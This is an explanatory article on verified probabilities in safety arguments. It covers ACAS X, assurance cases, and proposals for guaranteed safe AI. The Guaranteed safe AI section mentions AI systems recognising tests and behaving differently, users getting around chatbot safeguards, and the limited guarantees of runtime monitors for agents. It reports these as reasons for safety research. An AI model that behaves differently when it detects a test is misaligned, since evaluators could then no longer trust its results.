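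The intention quotient does not reflect this distinction. If we analyse each car separately and assume the other will not brake, both have a quotient of 1. Only their agency differs, at 0.8 for car 1 and 0.4 for car 2. The shares of 0.64 and 0.24 seem more useful for dividing the damages.

*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) notes that the exact value of a responsibility score may have no meaning of its own, although the scores can be used to rank causes by relevance. The same caution seems right for a quotient of 0.84.

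Related work studies causes instead of agents. *Foundations of probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (2022) builds on the idea that a cause raises the probability of its effect. By this criterion, the obstacle is a cause of the crash for the robot that always goes slow and pushes, because meeting it raises the crash probability from 0.164 to 0.3. It is not a cause for the robot that goes back, since that robot's crash probability is 1/26 both before and after it meets the obstacle.

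### Questioning the program

Judson and colleagues investigate a car's decisions without computing probabilities. Their tool, soid, translates the car's program into a logical formula. An investigator takes the situation from the car's log, changes some of the facts, and asks whether the car might or would have acted differently. An automated solver then either proves the answer for every case the question covers or returns a counterexample.

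In their test, a car enters a junction without the right of way because another car is signalling a right turn. The other car goes straight on, and they collide. Judson and colleagues trained three versions of the car by reinforcement learning. They rewarded the "standard" car for speed but heavily penalised it for crashes, rewarded the "impatient" car only for speed, and rewarded the "pathological" car mainly for crashing. All three enter the junction in the actual situation.

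Two changes to the situation distinguished the standard, impatient and pathological cars. When the investigator varied the other car's turn signal, only the standard car ever stayed where it was. When the investigator also varied the other car's position, the pathological car stayed in some cases too, but the impatient car always moved. The questions about the signal took about eight seconds each to answer, and those about the position took between two and five minutes.

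The tool keeps its answers separate instead of averaging them, so one well-chosen question can rule out an explanation that an average would leave open. It also needs no model of traffic or pedestrians. Without one, it can analyze only the car's decision and not the consequences, so it cannot calculate how much braking would have reduced the risk. It also requires a deterministic program and does not yet support deep neural networks.

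Because soid analyses the whole program, it can also examine errors outside the learned component. In a second test, a correct decision tree classified people's health risk from their body mass index. The surrounding code expected kilograms and metres but received pounds and inches, so the calculated index was far too low. Judson and colleagues took a person wrongly classified as low risk and asked whether any weight would have produced a high-risk result, and the solver found one in about four seconds.

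## What a verified probability contributes to a safety argument

A model checker can prove that a robot that always goes slow and back crashes with probability at most 0.04 per delivery, and a certificate lets anyone check the proof. Its operator, whose limit is 0.05, would like to conclude that the real robot is acceptably safe. That conclusion needs five more premises:

- The model covers the real environment.
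- The deployed robot follows the strategy in the model.
- The target states include all the harm that matters.
- The starting conditions and the time horizon match the robot's use.
- The resulting probability is low enough.

These premises concern the real robot and the people around it, so the evidence for them has to come from outside the model. If something the model leaves out, such as a freshly waxed floor, affects a share δ of deliveries, the real crash probability is at most 0.04 + δ, even if all of those deliveries end in a crash. The robot therefore meets its limit if δ is at most 0.01. But if a model checker proves a crash probability of 10⁻⁹ for a much better robot, and δ could be as high as 10⁻³, the proof supports an upper bound of only about 10⁻³ on the real crash probability.

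### ACAS X, a strategy computed from an MDP

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It replaces the hand-written rules of its predecessor, TCAS, with a strategy that its developers computed from an MDP. Other researchers checked that strategy, and regulators approved the system, so it shows how all five premises work in practice.

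*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the computation. A state records the height difference, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft meet horizontally. The actions are advisories such as "descend at 1,500 feet per minute". The other aircraft accelerates at random, and the pilot responds after a random delay. A near collision carries a large penalty, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a small one. A program works backwards from the moment when the aircraft meet, computes the expected penalty of every advisory in every state and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system looks up the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

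The table fixes every choice, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain. In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014) checked this chain for an early version of ACAS X. They wrote their own model checker because PRISM could not analyse even a simplified version of the model. From the worst starting state, 40 seconds before the aircraft meet, the probability of a near collision is 6.92 × 10⁻⁴. If the pilot obeys every advisory immediately, it is 2.30 × 10⁻⁸, about 30,000 times lower. Almost all the remaining risk therefore comes from slow or missing reactions.

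The program also produced the most likely ways for the system to fail when the pilot responds promptly. In one, the pilot's aircraft starts 1,000 feet below the other and is climbing fast enough to pass well above it. The other aircraft then begins to climb too. ACAS X orders a descent, but at that moment the other aircraft also starts to descend, and the two end up 100 feet apart. Simulations from the worst starting state would produce a near collision with a prompt pilot only about once in 43 million encounters.

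### Evidence that the model covers the environment

The Markov chain allows only certain heights and speeds, but real aircraft move continuously. Averaged over a range of starting states, the same table had a near-collision probability of 4.85 × 10⁻⁴ on a coarse grid and 2.90 × 10⁻⁴ on a finer one. Simulating 38.8 million encounters without a grid gave a probability between 2.48 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.58 × 10⁻⁴. The coarse grid overstated the risk, which is safer than understating it, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou point out that a grid is not guaranteed to err in this direction.

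Their simulation used the same equations of motion as the chain, so it tested the grid but not the equations. Evidence about real flight came from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States, which researchers used to build statistical models of how aircraft behave near one another. In *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system*, Genin, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) confirmed many findings from their own Markov chain with more detailed simulations of the full system. Even so, Blom, Hernandez Medel and colleagues think existing validation methods reflect sensor noise and differences between pilots only to a limited extent.

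Pilots can also behave in ways that a model leaves out. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed an instruction from air traffic control that contradicted their TCAS advisory. In von Essen and Giannakopoulou's model, a pilot either follows the advisory or manoeuvres at random, so the model does not represent a pilot who deliberately does the opposite. Under current procedures, pilots should give the advisory priority over air traffic control, which brings their behaviour closer to the model.

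The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the robot that helps people put on a coat. Its arm must first pick the coat off a peg, and the engineers want the probability that it does this within 90 seconds. Calinescu and colleagues note that the peg's position and the lighting affect the arm's speed and success rate, which therefore have to be measured in tests. A probability computed from tests in a bright room may be wrong for a dim one.

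### Evidence that the checked strategy is the deployed one

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou analysed an earlier version of ACAS X because they did not have access to the current one. The deployed system also interpolates between the entries in its table, averages over several possible states because its sensors are imprecise, and adds further costs in flight, for example to prevent descents near the ground.

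A seemingly harmless change to the strategy can raise the risk. When von Essen and Giannakopoulou recomputed the table on finer grids with the same costs, the new tables gave significantly fewer alerts but had a significantly higher near-collision probability. The total expected cost, which the computation minimises, was still lower because of the reduction in alerts. Because a finer table can be less safe, each new table needs to be checked separately.

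The strategy may also be only one part of the deployed software. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving car with three components: a planner that draws the path, a safety system that brakes if the car strays from the path towards an obstacle, and a controller that limits how quickly the wheels can turn at low speed. Each is reasonable alone, but on a sharp turn the steering limit makes the car stray, the safety system brakes, and the lower speed tightens the steering limit further. Checking only the planner's strategy would not reveal this interaction, which can leave the car stuttering in the middle of a junction.

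A low enough bound over all strategies removes the need for this premise, as long as the software can take only the actions in the model.

### Harm, exposure and acceptable risk

These studies use near collisions as a stand-in for actual collisions. A near collision usually means that two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. According to Katz and colleagues, fewer than one in ten such events is a collision, so this measure overestimates the risk of a collision. But von Essen and Giannakopoulou check the height difference only when the aircraft are at the same horizontal position, so two aircraft at the same height and 300 feet apart horizontally might not count.

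The target does not cover unnecessary alerts, though they can tire pilots and make them distrust the system. If distrust slows their reactions, it will also raise the collision risk. A system can meet its specification and still not prevent an accident. In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., although TCAS performed as intended. Katz and colleagues see the accident as a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters.

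The figure of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ also applies only to dangerous encounters, because von Essen and Giannakopoulou chose starting heights that make a collision likely. To turn it into a risk per flight hour, we need to know how often such encounters happen. If one near collision in ten is a collision, each encounter carries a collision risk of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. Passenger jets currently collide about once in 650 million flight hours. To stay at that rate, a jet could have only one such encounter about every 16,000 flight hours. We can't tell from the chain whether this is realistic. The delivery robot's operator has a similar problem, because a robot that just meets the limit of 0.05 per delivery is almost certain to crash at least once in 100 deliveries.

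Aviation engineers partly avoid having to know how often encounters occur by using the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. If both probabilities come from the same set of encounters, the frequency of those encounters cancels out. TCAS reduces the risk by an estimated factor of 8 when one aircraft has it (a ratio of about 0.125) and by a factor of 62 when both aircraft have it and both pilots respond (about 0.016). A low ratio shows that the system helps, but somebody still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

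### Compared with testing alone

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked a later version of the table by theorem proving instead of computing probabilities. They derived formulas for when following an advisory is certain to prevent a near collision, then compared the table with these formulas at all 648.6 billion grid points. For a pilot who reacts after three seconds, 2.3% of the points were counterexamples, where the table's advisory might lead to a near collision and a different one would be provably safe.

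In a similar counterexample, an aircraft is climbing and would pass the other safely. ACAS X issues an advisory not to climb, the pilot promptly levels off, and the two aircraft nearly collide about 20 seconds later. The cause was an inaccurate estimate of the time until the aircraft meet, which the developers began to improve. Ordinary software tests, which try to run every path through a program, would not be enough to find such errors because the important decisions depend on the numbers in the table.

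The 2.3% is a share of grid points, not a collision probability. It doesn't account for how often aircraft reach those points, and ACAS X might correct a bad advisory a few seconds later. The other 97.7% includes points where no advisory would be provably safe. Jeannin and colleagues also assume perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line, and they leave out the penalties that the system adds in flight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) allows the intruder to change course and proves that, under certain conditions, some manoeuvre always prevents a collision, but it does not show that ACAS X will choose that manoeuvre.

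Flight tests are worse than analysis of the table at confirming small probabilities, but they can find faults that the analysis cannot, such as those in the tracking software. During development, pilots flew 279 scripted encounters. Even if these had been a random sample of real encounters, a record without near collisions would show only that the probability of a near collision is below about 1%, at 95% confidence, which is not enough to confirm a figure of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. The tests did provide data for correcting the simulations. A further nine months of ordinary flights across the United States showed that the alert logic and the tracking software needed changes.

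A verified probability gives much stronger evidence than testing does about rare events that the model includes. It gives no evidence about events the model leaves out, but tests of the real system can reveal these if they happen often enough.

### Where the result sits in an assurance case

Engineers combine different kinds of evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents its assurance cases in the Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram. The main claim, called a goal, sits at the top and divides into smaller goals. Each branch ends in a "solution", a piece of evidence such as a test report or a proof. Notes attached to the goals state their context and assumptions.

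For the delivery robot, the main goal would be that it is acceptably safe in its corridor. The smaller goals might look like this:

| Goal | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The crash probability in the model is at most 0.04 | Model-checking result and certificate | An error in building the model's table |
| The model covers the corridor | Records of 10,000 trips | A new floor surface |
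| The robot follows the checked strategy | Comparison of its actions with the model's | A software update |
| "Crashed" covers the harm | Hazard analysis and incident reports | A parked robot that blocks a fire exit |
| The starting point and number of deliveries match | Delivery records | A second daily shift |
| The risk is acceptable | A decision by the operator and the people affected | Frail patients start using the corridor |

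The model-checking result supports only the first row. Most of the other rows can become false while the robot is in use, even though the proof remains correct.

ENTRUST, a method by Calinescu and colleagues, updates part of the safety argument automatically. In one of their examples, an underwater vehicle with three sensors has to take at least 20 accurate measurements every 10 metres without using too much energy. Engineers write the argument before the mission but leave a gap for the evidence that the vehicle meets these requirements, because the right settings depend on how well the sensors are working.

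In one simulated mission, a sensor slowed from four measurements per second to one. With its old settings, the vehicle would have taken only 13 accurate measurements every 10 metres. The controller used PRISM to check 147 combinations of speed and active sensors, discarded those that broke a requirement, and chose the one that used the fewest resources from the rest. It switched to a different sensor, sped up slightly and added the new results to the safety argument. Such a check took less than 1.5 seconds. If the controller finds no suitable settings within two seconds, it must stop the vehicle. The engineers verified this rule before the mission with UPPAAL, a model checker for timed systems.

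Their second example is a currency-trading service in which a trade must finish successfully with probability at least 0.9 (`P>=0.9 [ F "done" ]`). The probabilities of the steps come from the system's logs. When the reliability of one outside provider fell from 0.976 to 0.9, the controller switched to another.

Calinescu and colleagues assume that the requirements are complete and that the vehicle carries out its commands correctly, and they leave both claims to separate arguments. The controller can respond to a slower sensor because the sensor's speed is a parameter of the model. The model has no parameter for the vehicle being caught in a fishing net, so the argument might still appear complete if that happened.

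The argument also relies on PRISM's long record of successful use as evidence that its results are correct. A certificate for each result would be stronger evidence, because standard value iteration can stop far from the right answer. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs real-world testing before anyone could take it to a regulator.

### What regulators accept

Assurance cases are already common in nuclear energy, medical devices, air traffic control and defence. The approval of ACAS X shows what a regulator may expect in addition to a proof.

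Two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, develop the requirements through committees that include regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots' unions. The design team regularly reports its safety and alert figures to the committees, and other groups often evaluate the system independently. The resulting standard for the airliner version, RTCA DO-385A, specifies the required performance and tests and includes the decision logic as program code. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then tells manufacturers how to build compliant equipment in an order, TSO-C219, and approves the equipment's installation on each type of aircraft. Separate rules cover the training of pilots and controllers.

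The evidence continues to grow after approval. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X tells a pilot to manoeuvre, it also broadcasts a report, and agencies collect these reports to look for problems. The TCAS reports helped the designers of ACAS X reduce unwanted alerts.

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou expected their formal results to contribute to certification, and the FAA funded the work of Jeannin and colleagues. Katz and colleagues list formal methods among the validation tools, next to simulation and flight tests, which suggests that a proof can strengthen a certification application but not replace the rest of it. They add that systems containing neural networks will need new approval processes. For Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, the greatest barrier to certification is making sure that assumptions from earlier design stages agree with the formal model.

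### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose similar proofs for advanced AI. Each system would come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof anyone can check. An MDP, a PCTL formula and a model checker that issues certificates would be a small example, and the paper names PCTL and bounds on reachability probabilities as possible specifications. Developers would have to supply the guarantee for systems above some level of risk.

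Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in a system's safety. Testers can miss serious failures, and a system might recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The formula for failure-free runs gives only 63% confidence in that bound. Conditions can also change after the tests. Human drivers might get used to self-driving cars and start driving more aggressively around them, in which case the old record would no longer apply.

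An obvious objection, which they raise themselves, is that the world may be too complex to model adequately. The MDP for ACAS X describes two aircraft for 40 seconds with a handful of variables, and supporting it still took months of radar data and flight tests. The situations faced by an assistant that advises millions of people or manages a company's computers are not limited in this way.

A verifier can account for uncertainty in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps still holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound falls quickly as the number of steps grows. With ε = 0.001, it is about 0.90 after 100 steps and 0.37 after 1,000. To keep it at 0.99 over 1,000 steps, ε can be at most about 0.00001, and someone would have to show that the model is this accurate, presumably by testing it.

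They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. It might, but the AI only needs to predict what its chosen plan will do, and it can correct mistakes along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong. The AI's knowledge might also be spread across its weights in a form that no human can inspect.

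Another reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write models down, since other people can then criticise them, but a false assumption is just as dangerous when it is explicit.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour as nondeterministic. This avoids having to predict people, but it can make the worst case too pessimistic to be useful. If a pedestrian in the corridor may jump in front of the delivery robot at any moment, perhaps only a robot that never moves can be verified as safe.

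Writing the specification is difficult too. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, engineers would need a formal definition of harm and a detailed model of what people do with advice. They could avoid this by requiring only that it never gives advice it *believes* to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs.

Progress since 2024 has been clearest on narrow problems with hand-built models, such as the coat-dressing robot. For language-model agents, Dantas and colleagues identify the specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations of planning tasks into a formal language had the correct meaning. Monitoring agents while they run is more mature. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by 65%, but such monitors' guarantees cover only single steps or short periods.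 Dantas and colleagues give their lowest certainty rating to the evidence for seven of the field's nine main findings, so these figures could change substantially.
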